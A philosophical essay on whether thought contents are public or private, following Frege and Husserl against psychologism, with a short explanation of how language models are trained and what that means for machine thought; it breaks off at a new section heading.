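# Public Thoughts and Private Minds: Whether Shared Structure Fixes the Content of Thought, and What Follows for Language Models

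## The question and the distinctions it needs

The content of a thought is what someone thinks, as distinct from the act of thinking it and from the thing the thought is about. In the decades around 1900, the logician Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued that contents are not private mental items as pains and visual impressions are. Several people can think the same thing, disagree about it and teach it to others. Philosophers still disagree about what gives a thought its content if private experience does not. The dispute now also bears on language models, computer systems that learn from text and produce the kinds of sentences people use to express thoughts. Whether these systems experience anything remains an open question.

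### Act, attitude, content and object

Ruth, an astronomer, writes "Venus is a planet" in her lecture notes. Tomasz, who is nine, says the same sentence when his teacher asks for a fact about the sky. A language model produces it in reply to a question about the solar system.

Ruth's act of thinking is an event that happens in her on a Tuesday morning and ends when her attention moves on. Tomasz's act is a separate event that happens in him. Ruth's attitude is the stance she takes. She believes that Venus is a planet, while a pupil who confuses planets with stars might doubt it. The content is what comes after the word "that", and it stays the same when the attitude changes. The object is Venus itself, which orbited the Sun long before anyone thought about it.

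Husserl distinguished attitude from content by holding the attitude fixed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* recounts, he compared the assertion that 2 × 2 = 4 with the assertion that Ibsen is the principal founder of modern dramatic realism. Both are judgements, but they judge different things. He called what they share "quality" and what differs "matter". Frege divided the attitude further. In a manuscript of 1897, excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he distinguishes thinking a thought, judging (inwardly recognising that the thought is true) and asserting (communicating that recognition). Tomasz might understand what his teacher tells him about Venus on Monday but accept it only on Thursday. The model's printed sentence has the grammatical form of an assertion, but the form alone does not show that anyone, or anything, has judged.

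The content of a thought is distinct from its object, because one can think of the same object in different ways. Venus is both the Evening Star (Hesperus) and the Morning Star (Phosphorus). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes a woman, Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining but does not believe that Phosphorus is, because she thinks the second name belongs to another planet. She makes no logical mistake. The belief she holds and the one she lacks have the same object but different contents. Frege made the distinction more bluntly, saying that Mont Blanc, with all its snow and ice, is not part of the thought that Mont Blanc is more than 4,000 metres high. A thought can also have content without having an object. Chemists once had intelligible beliefs about phlogiston, which does not exist.

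"Content" is a technical term, and Crane (2012) warns in *In Defence of Psychologism* that philosophers have no agreed account of it. He takes the content of a state to be the way the state represents its object, so a content need not be true or false. For example, someone can picture a pig in the garden without thinking *that* there is a pig in the garden. Frege's arguments concern contents that can be true or false, such as the content of "Venus is a planet", so their conclusions may not apply to mental pictures.

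The last distinction is between a sentence's type, its tokens and its content. Ruth's written sentence, Tomasz's spoken one and the model's on-screen one are three tokens (particular marks or noises) of one type. Sameness of type is poor evidence for sameness of content. "I am tired" is one sentence type, but its content changes with the speaker. "Venus is bright" might be about the planet or the tennis player. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues partly from such ambiguities, claiming that only a speaker's intentions can settle many of them. Conversely, Frege pointed out that different sentences, such as an active one and its passive counterpart, can express the same thought. So the letter-for-letter match between the model's sentence and Ruth's doesn't settle whether the model's has the same content, or any content at all.

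### Intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Intentions in the everyday sense, such as Ruth's plan to buy a telescope, are intentional states, but so are her beliefs, fears and memories. Brentano held that mental states are directed at objects, that these objects have what he called "intentional inexistence", and that all mental phenomena and no others have this feature. According to PhilPapers' *Brentano*, the natural reading of the 1874 passage is that the objects exist in the thinker's own mind, though scholars dispute whether he later changed his view. Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, complains that analytic philosophers have often misread him. The natural reading has the awkward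 consequence that Ruth and Tomasz, each directed at an object that exists only in his or her own mind, are not thinking about the same thing.

Sentences are also about things, and on a common view they borrow this aboutness from the minds of the people who use them. Whether all aboutness outside minds is borrowed is disputed, but even if some is not, a writer of meaningful sentences need not be a thinker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues, for example, that one theory of linguistic function might show that a model's words have truth-conditions without giving any reason to ascribe mental properties to the model.

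### Individuation, source and possession

It is easy to ask "what is a thought?" and have three questions in mind at once.

**Individuating** contents means saying when two contents are the same. In 1906 Frege proposed that two sentences express the same thought if anyone who recognises the content of either as true must immediately recognise the content of the other as true. He set aside differences of tone. "The Morning Star is a planet" and "the Evening Star is a planet" fail this test, as Ava's case shows.

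The question of **source** is what gives a mental state its content. Ruth's belief is about Venus and not Mercury. This might be because of her experience of seeing the planet, the inferences she is ready to draw, a causal chain running back to Venus, or the practice of the astronomers who taught her the name. The question is hard because a belief seems to be a local state of the believer, while the thing it is about may be millions of kilometres away. The believer may also never have encountered it. The Stanford entry notes that Ava can have beliefs about the French politician Lionel Jospin without having seen him in person.

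**Possession** concerns what a thinker must be like to have a state with a given content. Frege said least about this question. He called the relation between thinker and thought "grasping", admitted that the word was a metaphor, and described the process as perhaps the most mysterious of all. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, collects the conditions he did set. Grasping a thought requires a thinker, a special mental capacity that Frege called the power of thinking, and something in the thinker's consciousness that is "aimed at" the thought. Niel (2025), in *Reason, Thinking, Geist*, likewise takes Frege to treat thinking as what connects a mind with thoughts that exist independently of it.

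The answers to these questions can be unconnected. For example, two performances are of the same sonata because of the notes, but we can't infer from this what a pianist needs to play it. A pianist needs fingers, which are not part of the sonata.

### What "public" and "private" mean

The word "private" needs similar care, since it has at least three uses.

Something can be private in three senses. The first is that only one mind can have it. Tomasz may have a headache just like Ruth's, but he cannot have hers. The second is that only one mind can know it. Ruth's headache is not obviously private in this way, because her doctor can know that she has one, though perhaps nobody else can know exactly how it feels. Frege thought that two people looking at a green field cannot compare their impressions of green, or any of their other "ideas", his word for sensations, images, feelings and the like.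 The third is that its owner cannot express it to others. Ruth can say that she has a headache, but it is a further question whether words could convey its exact quality.

A thing is public in the corresponding senses if several minds can have it, if several can know it, or if one person can express it to another. To "have" a content is to be in a state with that content, not to own it as Ruth owns her headache. In Frege's picture, the thinker owns the thinking but not the thought. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Frege's standard that anyone "sufficiently familiar with the language" can grasp the sense of a word. Crane connects the first sense with the third: if propositions are what people express when they communicate, then many people can grasp the same one, and there is no private part that in principle can't be expressed.

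Frege himself admitted an exception to the view that thoughts are public. He wrote that everyone is presented to himself in a special way in which he is presented to no one else, so when his character Dr Lauben thinks about his own wound, only Dr Lauben can grasp that thought. Interpreters disagree about the passage. Skiba, in *Frege's Unthinkable Thoughts*, proposes a middle position on which all thoughts are public but some of their component senses are private. The difficulty doesn't affect "Venus is a planet", which contains no "I", but it does mean that the claim that *all* thoughts are public needs its own argument.

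### The inference from public contents to machine thought

With these terms in place, a tempting line of reasoning about language models looks like this:

1. Contents are public: two minds can have the same one.
2. Sensations are private: no two minds can have the same one.
3. So contents do not consist of sensations.
4. So a system without sensations may have thoughts.

Steps 1 and 2 use "public" and "private" in the sense of what a mind can have, and in that sense step 3 follows. If the content of Ruth's belief consisted of her own visual impressions, Tomasz could not have it. The sense concerning knowledge would not support the same inference, since two people might have the same content without either being able to find out.

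One reply to step 3 uses the distinction between type and token. Ruth's impression of a bright point at dusk is a particular episode that only she has, but Tomasz may have an impression of the same type. Someone who thinks that content depends on experience can say that they share a type of experience. Frege's remark that ideas are beyond comparison is an objection to this, but the fact that nobody can compare two impressions does not show that they differ. So steps 1 to 3 rule out contents made of particular sensations, but they do not rule out a theory that appeals to types of experience.

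The move from 3 to 4 depends on what "may" means. If it means only that step 3 gives no reason to deny thoughts to the system, the move is fair. Step 3 defeats the argument that thoughts are made of sensations, so that a thing without sensations has nothing to make them from. But if step 4 means that thinking without sensations is really possible, it does not follow, because step 3 concerns what contents consist of and step 4 concerns what a thinker needs. The stronger reading requires a premise about possession, namely that *a thinker can have contents of this kind without having sensations*. A general rule that a thinker needs only what contents consist of cannot supply that premise, because the rule is no more plausible than the claim that pianists need only notes.

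Frege shows that someone can accept step 3 without accepting step 4. He insisted that thoughts are not ideas, but he also wrote that human beings cannot think without having ideas. Because he restricted this remark to humans, it does not count against step 4 either. Frege's interpreters disagree about why ideas are needed. Wolfgang Malzkorn takes them to be the means by which a person grasps a thought. Rousse replies that a feeling or a mental picture cannot carry the content of a sentence, and that people grasp thoughts through their capacity to use language, which includes the ability to tell an assertion from a mere venting of feeling. On Rousse's account, ideas are mostly incidental, although a human thinker still needs perceptible or imagined words to think with. A possession premise modelled on Malzkorn's reading would count heavily against the claim that a system without sensations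 can grasp thoughts. A premise modelled on Rousse's would shift the focus to what the system can do with language, but would leave open whether a non-human could have that capacity without any inner life.

Step 4 also speaks of "a system without sensations", and it is a separate question whether a given language model is one.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with a very large collection of text, which software cuts into pieces, each a word or part of a word. Engineers call the pieces "tokens", a different use of the term from the philosophers'. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. After "Venus is a", it might give "planet" a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over "goddess", "hot" and thousands of others. The training program then looks up the piece that actually came next and computes a penalty,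 usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

loss = −ln *p*(next piece | preceding pieces)

If the next piece was "planet", the loss is about 0.69. If the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The program adjusts the model's numerical settings, called "weights", by tiny amounts in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write text, the model picks a piece according to its probabilities, adds it to the text so far and predicts again.

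The model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of simple connected units before making a prediction. Most current models are "transformers", in which a mechanism called attention lets the vector for one piece incorporate information from others. The vector for "Venus" therefore changes depending on whether the sentence is about orbits or tennis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes the layers as building increasingly abstract representations out of features that nobody wrote in by hand. Engineers ordinarily call such inner patterns "representations", but their use of the word does not settle whether the patterns are about anything in Brentano's sense.

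After this first stage, which takes weeks or months, developers train the model further. They may train it on a smaller set of examples from one field, or reward outputs that people prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that pass a check for correctness. So when a finished model prints "Venus is a planet", the frequency of such sentences in its training text only partly explains the output, because human preferences and, in some fields, checks for correctness have also shaped its answers.

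Leading systems do not learn from text alone. According to the same report, the first stage of training can include text, pictures and audio, and developers connect models to web browsers, memory and other software tools so that they can carry out tasks under limited human supervision. Such a system could take in a photograph of the evening sky and look up where Venus ought to be. This weakens any argument that assumes a machine has access only to words, though an image reaches the model as numbers, and processing those numbers may or may not involve anything like seeing. Adding tools also complicates the question of possession. The report distinguishes a *model* from a *system*, which combines one or more models with an interface, tools and other components, so anyone who claims that a machine thinks that Venus is a planet has to say which of the two is the thinker.

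## Whether logic describes how minds work

Ruth believes that Venus is a planet of the Sun and that all such planets move in ellipses, so she concludes that Venus moves in an ellipse. Her inference is an event in her mind, and a psychologist could study its causes. The conclusion also follows from her beliefs, and it would follow even if she were too tired to draw it. Logical psychologism is the view that psychology explains both why she draws the conclusion and why it follows, because the laws of logic either are laws of psychology or rest on them.

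Frege and Husserl attacked this view during a dispute in German-speaking philosophy that lasted from about 1890 to 1914. The dispute was heated partly because philosophers and psychologists were competing for jobs. Kusch, in *Psychologism, History of*, reports that experimental psychologists worked in philosophy departments, where they held one full professorship in 1873 and ten of the 44 in 1913. Critics accused more than 130 philosophers of psychologism, though even at the time people disagreed about how many of them held it.

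### Two arguments for logical psychologism

One argument starts from what logic is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) attributes it to Wilhelm Jerusalem and Christoph Sigwart:

1. Logic is the theory of judgements, concepts and inferences.
2. Judgements, concepts and inferences are human mental entities.
3. All human mental entities fall within psychology.
4. So logic is a part of psychology.

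Another, which the same entry finds in Wilhelm Wundt, starts from the fact that logic guides people:

1. A discipline that tells people what they ought to do must rest on a science that describes and explains.
2. Logic tells people how they ought to think.
3. The only science that can play this part for logic is empirical psychology.
4. So logic must rest on psychology.

Critics often answered Wundt's argument by saying that psychology describes how people think, while logic lays down how they ought to. In *Logical Investigations*, Husserl (1900) considered this reply too weak, because thinking as one ought to is still thinking, so a defender of psychologism can say that psychology covers it too. The philosopher Theodor Lipps, whom Husserl quotes, held that logic is "a physics of thinking or it is nothing at all". Another charge was that psychologism is circular, since psychologists must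 reason logically. Husserl rejected this too, because psychologists reason according to logical rules without using them as premises, much as an artist can make beautiful things while knowing no aesthetics.

Husserl accepted Wundt's first premise and rejected the third. The algebraic truth that (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *a*² − *b*² yields the rule that to multiply the sum of two numbers by their difference, one finds the difference of their squares. The rule guides people's thinking, but it rests on algebra, not on a study of people doing sums. The rules of logic could likewise rest on truths about what follows from what. Psychology would still help with advice suited to human limitations, such as which notation to use. Richard Kroner, a Neo-Kantian, denied the first premise. He thought that the norm "every reasoner ought to think what is true" doesn't need to rest on a description of a good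 reasoner, because that description gets its meaning from the norm.

Husserl pointed out that the argument from subject matter would also turn arithmetic into psychology, since numbers come from counting and sums from adding, which are both mental activities. He traced the error to the word "judgement", which can mean either the act of judging or the content judged. Logicians who discuss the judgement that 2 × 2 = 4 mean the content. This reply depends on the distinction between act and content, which Jerusalem rejected.

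### Being true and being taken to be true

Frege gave his answer in the foreword to his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (*Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, 1893). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with an ambiguity in the phrase "law of thought", since a law can describe what happens, as the laws of physics do, or prescribe what to do, as moral laws do. Frege held that every descriptive law also yields a prescription, because people ought to think in accordance with the facts. The laws of geometry and physics therefore prescribe how to think, just as the laws of logic do. Frege took the laws of logic to describe truth, and the fact that they also prescribe how to think does not show that they describe how people think.

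Psychological laws describe what Frege called taking-to-be-true. They state the conditions under which people accept a judgement or an inference. Suppose psychologists find that most people accept this reasoning: "If that light is Venus, it is bright. It is bright. So it is Venus." The finding could be an accurate law of taking-to-be-true, but if the light is Jupiter, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. People who followed a rule based on the finding would keep reasoning this way. The rule could be used to bring a dissenter into line with the majority, but not to show that the majority was wrong. Frege's main target was the logician Benno Erdmann, who identified truth with general agreement, a view that rules out a mistake shared by everyone.

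Psychologism has better versions than this. Lipps took correct thinking to be thinking that follows its own nature, free from custom and inclination, rather than average thinking. The laws of such thinking could be used to correct thinking that custom or inclination had disturbed. The Dutch philosopher Gerardus Heymans went further and denied that people ever break the laws of logic. He thought that someone who draws a wrong conclusion has misunderstood the premises. The people in the Venus example might have understood "if" as "only if", in which case their inference was valid.

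Husserl's answer works against both. The laws of mechanics explain why a calculating machine produces the digits it does, but we need arithmetic to tell whether the digits are right. Nobody would cite a theorem about numbers to explain the mechanism. He added that the machine understands neither itself nor the meaning of what it does, but his point does not depend on that. Even if some being always reasoned perfectly, the laws that caused its thoughts would differ from the standards those thoughts met. Lipps therefore needs to prove that undisturbed human thinking arrives at the truth, and he cannot do so by defining truth as whatever such thinking arrives at.

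Frege conceded that the most basic laws of logic have no logical justification, because nothing more basic is available to justify them. He denied that human nature could justify them instead. Even if our psychology or biology compels us to accept a law, that is not a reason to think the law is true.

### Vagueness, probability and mental events

In the *Prolegomena*, the first volume of the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl argued that the laws of logic are not psychological. If they were, they would be vague, merely probable and about mental events, and he thought they were none of these.

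The charge that psychological laws are vague is the weakest. Husserl observed that psychology had produced only rough generalisations, for example about how one idea leads to another, whereas the laws of the syllogism are exact. Moritz Schlick, later the central figure of the Vienna Circle, replied in 1910 that one could just as well argue that some psychological laws must be exact, because logical structures are exact and result from psychological processes. He was right that insisting all psychological laws are vague begs the question, since the state of psychology in 1900 doesn't show what its laws must be like. But Husserl had foreseen this reply and answered that exactness alone would not help.

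Husserl's reason was that people can know even an exact law of nature only by induction. Newton's law of gravitation fits the observations, but so do infinitely many slightly different formulas whose predictions differ by less than measurement error. By contrast, no one regards the law that if all As are Bs and all Bs are Cs, then all As are Cs as a good conjecture that the next batch of As might overturn. Husserl concluded that we know the laws of logic by insight, not induction.

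Heymans accepted that logic is probable. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "probably all human beings reject contradiction", and he attributed our special confidence in logic to the fact that we test it every hour of our lives. But his statement concerns what people reject, so it leaves open whether they are right to reject it. Later work in logic gives some reason to doubt Husserl's confidence in insight. Some logicians now work with systems that accept certain contradictions without accepting every statement, so even the principle of non-contradiction has serious rivals. This is a reason to be less certain which logical laws are correct, but not to think that the correct ones are psychological, because a law can be open to revision without being about minds.

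Husserl's remaining charge is that psychologism gives logic the wrong subject. John Stuart Mill had traced the principle of non-contradiction to the fact that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. On this reading, the principle is that nobody can believe something and its contradictory at the same time. Husserl doubted that this was true of people who are delirious or taken in by a fallacy. More importantly, it differs from the logical principle. Ruth can believe that Venus is a planet while one of her pupils believes that it is not. The logical principle is that these two beliefs are not both correct, and it would still hold if nobody had either of them.

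Jack Meiland defended Erdmann in 1976 by distinguishing what a statement is about from what makes it true. Gravity makes the laws of planetary motion true, even though the laws are not about gravity. Similarly, the principle of non-contradiction might be true for human beings because of how their minds work, even though the principle is not about minds. Meiland suggested that people who deny the principle, as Hegel did, can utter the denial without managing to think it.

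Meiland's distinction is enough to block Husserl's argument as it stands, since a law can depend on facts that it does not mention. But the planets might not have moved in ellipses if gravity had worked differently. If logic depends on the human mind in the same way, then different minds might have had a different logic.

### Truth relative to a species

Erdmann held that the laws of logic have only "hypothetical" necessity, meaning that they are necessary as long as human thinking keeps its present character. In a 1907 reply to Husserl, he pointed out that our thinking had developed from simpler forms, so nobody could rule out that it would develop further and need other norms, although he saw no reason to expect this.

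Husserl used the term "species relativism" for the view that what is true for a species is whatever its constitution makes it count as true. He believed that every kind of psychologism led to this view, which he thought absurd. It allows the same content to be true for human beings and false for another species, but it is part of the meaning of "true" and "false" that no content is both. If the other species means something else by "true", the dispute is only about words, as it would be if that species used "tree" for what we call a proposition. He also argued that if all truth came from the human constitution, there would be no truth without human beings, which is contradictory because it would then be true that there was no truth.

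Many readers have found these arguments circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dagfinn Føllesdal reduced the main one to the claim that denying absolute truth is contradictory because truth is absolute. Meiland (1977) showed how a relativist could escape the contradiction. If "true-for-humans" is a single predicate that does not contain the ordinary word "true", a content can be true-for-humans and false-for-Martians without being both true and false. Husserl therefore has no refutation that starts from the relativist's own premises. But the relativist still has to explain what "true-for-humans" means beyond "accepted by humans", since that meaning alone would make it the same as Frege's taking-to-be-true.

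Husserl and Meiland both raised another difficulty for Erdmann. His evidence that logic belongs to our constitution was that we cannot conceive of any alternative, but then it is unclear how he could conceive of a different logic for different beings. Remmel Nunn (1978) suggested that human beings might be like an automaton that systematically makes a certain formal mistake and never finds it, because it checks for mistakes using the same built-in rules. The analogy makes sense of a limit that we could not think beyond. But because it describes the automaton as making a *mistake*, it illustrates undetectable error at least as well as it illustrates a second kind of truth.

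### Truths that nobody has judged

Sigwart called it a fiction that a judgement could be true without any mind thinking it. Husserl objected that, on this view, the law of gravitation would not have been true before Newton, although it is meant to hold for all times.

Sigwart replied that Husserl had confused truth with reality. Only assertions and opinions can be true or false, he argued, and these need someone to make or hold them. The planets moved before Newton just as they do now, but human knowledge contained no true sentence about gravitation. Once Newton had formulated the law, it was true of the past as well. Schlick also held that truths depend on us even though the facts do not.

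This is a good reply to the complaint that the planets would have had to wait for Newton. It also gives Frege most of what he wanted, since whether Newton was right depends on how the planets move, not on whether anyone accepts his theory. The remaining dispute is about what kind of thing is true or false. Husserl's position is more modest than his talk of eternal truths suggests. He treated "it is the truth that..." as equivalent to the claim that there *could have been* thinkers with insight into judgements to that effect. Sigwart could almost agree, because he could say that if anyone had judged the law true in 1600, they would have been right. But in saying this he would be referring to the same law that Newton later formulated, which nobody was judging in 1600. He must therefore explain what makes two possible acts of judging judgements of the same thing, even if he doesn't place the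 law in an ideal realm.

### Whether differently constituted minds can share a content

In a 1905 passage translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerusalem argued that one can attend to either the act of judging or its content, but that neither can change while the other stays the same. On his view, if two species had totally different constitutions, no judgement of one would have the same content as a judgement of the other. He therefore saw nothing absurd in restricting truth to human knowledge, but he did find Husserl's talk of identical contents absurd.

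If Jerusalem is right, Husserl's main objection to species relativism fails, because different species would share no content that could be true for one and false for the other. This would apply beyond logic too, so a machine whose constitution differed totally from a human being's could not think what Ruth thinks about Venus, however closely its sentences matched hers.

But Jerusalem's view also removes the disagreement that made relativism interesting. If members of another species seem to deny that 2 × 2 = 4, they are denying something else, and none of their beliefs conflict with ours. His premise is also too strong. If *every* change in the act changes the content, then Ruth cannot think on Wednesday what she thought on Tuesday, and she and Tomasz cannot agree about anything. Jerusalem could reply that only large differences in constitution change the content. But then different acts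 can have the same content, and he has to say which differences are large enough to change it.

Husserl must say that a thinker's constitution has no bearing on what makes a content the one it is, and he did say that truth is the same whether human beings, angels or gods judge it. On this view, constitution affects only which contents a thinker can reach and how, so angels might calculate by other methods but would not have different theorems. He estimated that a normal adult needs about five years to understand the theory of Abelian functions, a difficult part of mathematics, and imagined that a human being might need a thousand to understand the mathematics of angels.

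The *Prolegomena* illustrates this claim more than it proves it. Husserl points out that countless people know that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, and that what they know is the same. But they are all human, so the example shows only that different acts within one species can have the same content. To extend the claim to every possible thinker, he needed a positive theory of what contents are, which he set out in the next volume.

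### Psychologism about content without psychologism about logic

Even if Frege and Husserl were right about logic, the content of a thought could still consist in features of the thinker's experience. In one of Husserl's own examples, three books on a table outnumber two books in a cupboard because 3 is greater than 2. Both collections consist of books, but the arithmetical law is not about books, and nobody needs to study books to establish it. Similarly, contents could consist of types of experience and still obey logical laws that do not depend on psychology.

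Even if a law about propositions would then be a law about experiences, it need not imply that any experiences exist, because a general law need not imply that anything falls under it. Husserl might object that it would, but he himself wrote that the law of gravitation would still hold if there were no masses left to attract each other. Frege's distinction also still holds, because even if Ruth's experience makes her thought the thought that Venus is a planet, whether that thought is true depends on Venus.

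Franz Brentano came close to this position. According to Mulligan (1995), in *Psychologism And Its History Revalued*, Brentano held that logic deals with mental episodes, but argued at length, without appealing to ideal objects, that logical connections are not causal. Mulligan adds that the Polish logicians Leśniewski and Kotarbiński also did without such objects, and that nobody could suspect them of psychologism. So one can reject psychologism about logic without accepting that thoughts exist apart from minds. To show that contents do not consist in experience, one needs an argument about experience itself, and Frege believed he had one in the fact that no one can have another person's ideas.

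## Frege on private ideas and shared thoughts

Frege's argument that thoughts are not experiences relies on a distinction from his 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference". A name's reference is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" have the same reference but different senses. The ideas (sensations, images and feelings) that go with either name may vary between hearers.

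### Why senses are neither objects nor ideas

Nobody needs astronomy to know that the Morning Star is the Morning Star, but astronomers had to discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star. If a name contributed only its object to a thought, both sentences would express the same thought, and astronomers would have had nothing to discover.

Frege makes this reasoning explicit with a test for different thoughts. Someone in Ava's position might accept that the Morning Star is a body illuminated by the Sun and reject the same claim about the Evening Star. If the two sentences expressed a single thought, she would be accepting and rejecting the same thought. But she has made no mistake in logic, so the thoughts must differ. The sentences differ only in a name, and both names have the same reference, so the difference between the thoughts must come from the names' senses.

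The test assumes that a rational person who understands two sentences cannot accept and reject the same thought at the same time. This is open to doubt, because someone might learn the words "gorse" and "furze" on separate holidays and believe that gorse grows on a certain hill but furze does not, even though both words name the same plant and seem to have the same meaning. Frege could answer that this person has not fully understood both words. But then he needs a way to tell whether someone understands a word without already knowing which thoughts are the same.

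Frege used "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse, to distinguish a name's sense from the ideas people connect with it. A painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name. One may picture the horse's flank while another remembers the feel of a saddle. Even one person's ideas change from day to day, so strictly we should say whose idea we mean and when they had it. But we can speak simply of *the* sense, because many people can share it. Frege thought it hard to deny that humanity has a common store of thoughts, which each generation passes to the next.

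Frege considered the reply that people may attach different senses to a word, just as they attach different ideas. He agreed, but held that two people can still grasp the same sense, whereas they cannot have the same idea.

Frege's best-known illustration is of someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina to the idea. The image in the telescope shows the Moon from only one side and depends on where the telescope stands, but several observers can use it. Each has a separate retinal image. So something can present an object from a limited point of view without being private. The analogy is imperfect because the image in the telescope is physical and has a location, and Frege denied that senses have a location.

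### The marks of an idea

Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), returned to the contrast and listed four marks that distinguish ideas from things in the outer world:

1. Nobody can see, touch, smell, taste or hear an idea. When Frege looks at a green meadow, he has an impression of green, but what he sees is the meadow.
2. People *have* ideas, and an idea that someone has belongs to the contents of that person's consciousness.
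3. An idea needs a bearer. The meadow and its frogs are there whether or not he looks at them, but a pain cannot drift about the world without anyone whose pain it is.
4. Each idea has only one bearer, so no two people have the same idea.

Frege supported the fourth mark, that each idea has only one bearer, by saying that if two people had the same idea, it would exist independently of each of them. This does not quite follow, because a thing can need a bearer and still have more than one, as a duet depends on two singers. His better reason was that belonging to my consciousness is part of what makes an idea mine, so anyone else's idea is a different one. This makes the fourth mark close to a definition.

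Frege's definition still allows people to know about ideas they do not have. He describes a patient in pain whose doctor calls in a colleague. Only the patient has the pain, but both doctors think about it and try to find its cause. Each doctor also has an idea of the pain, but they are trying to treat the pain itself, not that idea. An idea can therefore be a common object of thought for people who do not have it.

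### The argument from the Pythagorean theorem

Frege then asked whether the thought expressed by the Pythagorean theorem could be an idea. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each idea has only one bearer.
2. Suppose that the thought expressed by the theorem is an idea.
3. Then what Ruth accepts when she accepts the theorem differs from what Tomasz accepts. There is no such thing as *the* Pythagorean theorem, only her theorem and his.
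4. Two people contradict each other only if one accepts and the other rejects the same thought.
5. So Ruth and Tomasz can never contradict each other about the theorem.
6. For the same reason, there is no science on which many people can work together. Ruth has her science and Tomasz has his.
7. But people do contradict each other, and there are common sciences.
8. So the thought is not an idea.

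Frege compared a dispute between owners of private thoughts to a quarrel over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine, in which each person means the note in his own pocket and understands "genuine" in his own way. He had made a similar point in 1897. According to *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he wrote that two fantasies contradict each other no more than two eddies in a river do. He thought the same of movements of atoms in the brain, since events just happen and are neither true nor false.

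Frege replied at length to the sceptic who would reject step 7 because other people might be part of a dream. The sceptic assumes that people can think only about their own ideas. But ideas need a bearer, and the bearer is not itself an idea. When I judge that I am not in pain, I am thinking about myself, and I am not one of my ideas. If I can do that, nothing rules out thinking about other people too. Frege admitted that this does not prove that other people exist, but he thought their existence so probable that he could not distinguish the probability from certainty.

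The banknote example has a more serious difficulty. It makes the dispute look pointless because each person is talking *about* his own note. But someone can believe that thoughts *are* ideas without believing that they are *about* ideas, as the example of the doctors shows. Similarly, two travellers can carry private, hand-drawn maps of the same coast, and if one map has a harbour where the other has a cliff, at least one of them is wrong.

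Frege answers this at the start of the essay. A picture counts as true only if someone intends it to represent something, such as Cologne Cathedral, and to match it in certain respects. The question is then whether the sentence "This picture matches Cologne Cathedral" is true, and the sense of that sentence is what is true or false. This shows that an image alone is not enough for truth, but it does not show that whatever must be added can be shared.

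### Could two minds have ideas of the same kind?

This argument, too, is open to the reply that two people may have separate ideas of the same type. Suppose Ruth and Tomasz have each bought a copy of the same railway timetable. Burning her copy would not damage his, but they can both look up the 9.15 and disagree about whether it will run. If the Pythagorean theorem were a *kind* of idea, Ruth and Tomasz could each have an idea of that kind, and they would contradict each other if she accepted hers and he rejected his. Step 1 would still be true of each particular idea, but step 5 would no longer follow.

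Kamangar (2021), in *Thinking Fregean Thoughts*, distinguishes qualitative from numerical identity. Two new coins from the same mint may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. On her reading, Frege denies that two people can have numerically identical ideas, and that anyone can establish that two people's ideas are qualitatively identical.

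The second denial comes from the 1892 essay, where Frege wrote that we can sometimes establish that two people's ideas or sensations differ, but that an exact comparison is impossible "because we cannot have both ideas together in the same consciousness". If he is right, Ruth cannot find out whether her impression of green is exactly like Tomasz's. That limits what people can know, but the objection requires only that the ideas be alike, which they can be even if nobody can compare them exactly.

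In 1918 Frege made a stronger claim. He imagined walking with a colour-blind companion who cannot find a strawberry among its leaves. He asked whether the companion sees the leaf as red, the berry as green, or both in some colour that Frege has never seen, and he called these questions unanswerable and, strictly speaking, nonsensical. When "red" describes a sense impression rather than a strawberry, he argued, the word applies only within the speaker's own consciousness. Even if an idea could vanish from one mind just as an idea appeared in another, nobody could say whether it was the same idea.

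If comparisons between minds make no sense, two minds cannot share a kind of idea, and the objection fails. But then it also makes no sense to say that two people's ideas *differ* in quality, as Frege does. Later in the same essay he allows that two people may have similar sense impressions. He also argues that two people looking at one tree have markedly different visual impressions, because their retinal images differ. The companion's failure to find the strawberry is also evidence about his impressions. So Frege relies on comparisons drawn from the causes and effects of impressions, and these suggest that comparison between minds is imprecise rather than meaningless.

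Frege might argue instead that mathematicians establish that they mean the same theorem by checking each other's proofs, without comparing mental images. But people could tell water from oil long before anyone knew water's chemical composition. Similarly, the way people recognise that two thoughts are the same may not reveal what makes them the same.

The Bucephalus example gives Frege a better reply. The painter and the zoologist can both think that Bucephalus was a horse, even if one pictures a flank and the other a skeleton. The relevant kind of idea must be broad enough to include both pictures, but narrow enough to separate thoughts about the Morning Star from thoughts about the Evening Star, even in someone who pictures the same white dot for both. Grouping ideas by resemblance among images and feelings gives the wrong result in both cases. A defender could group them by what they are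 ideas of and how they present it, but that defines the kinds by sense, which they were supposed to explain. The reply is strong against theories that build thoughts out of mental pictures and feelings. It has less force if there is a distinctive experience of thinking that Bucephalus was a horse, which the painter and the zoologist could share despite their different pictures.

### Dr Lauben's wound

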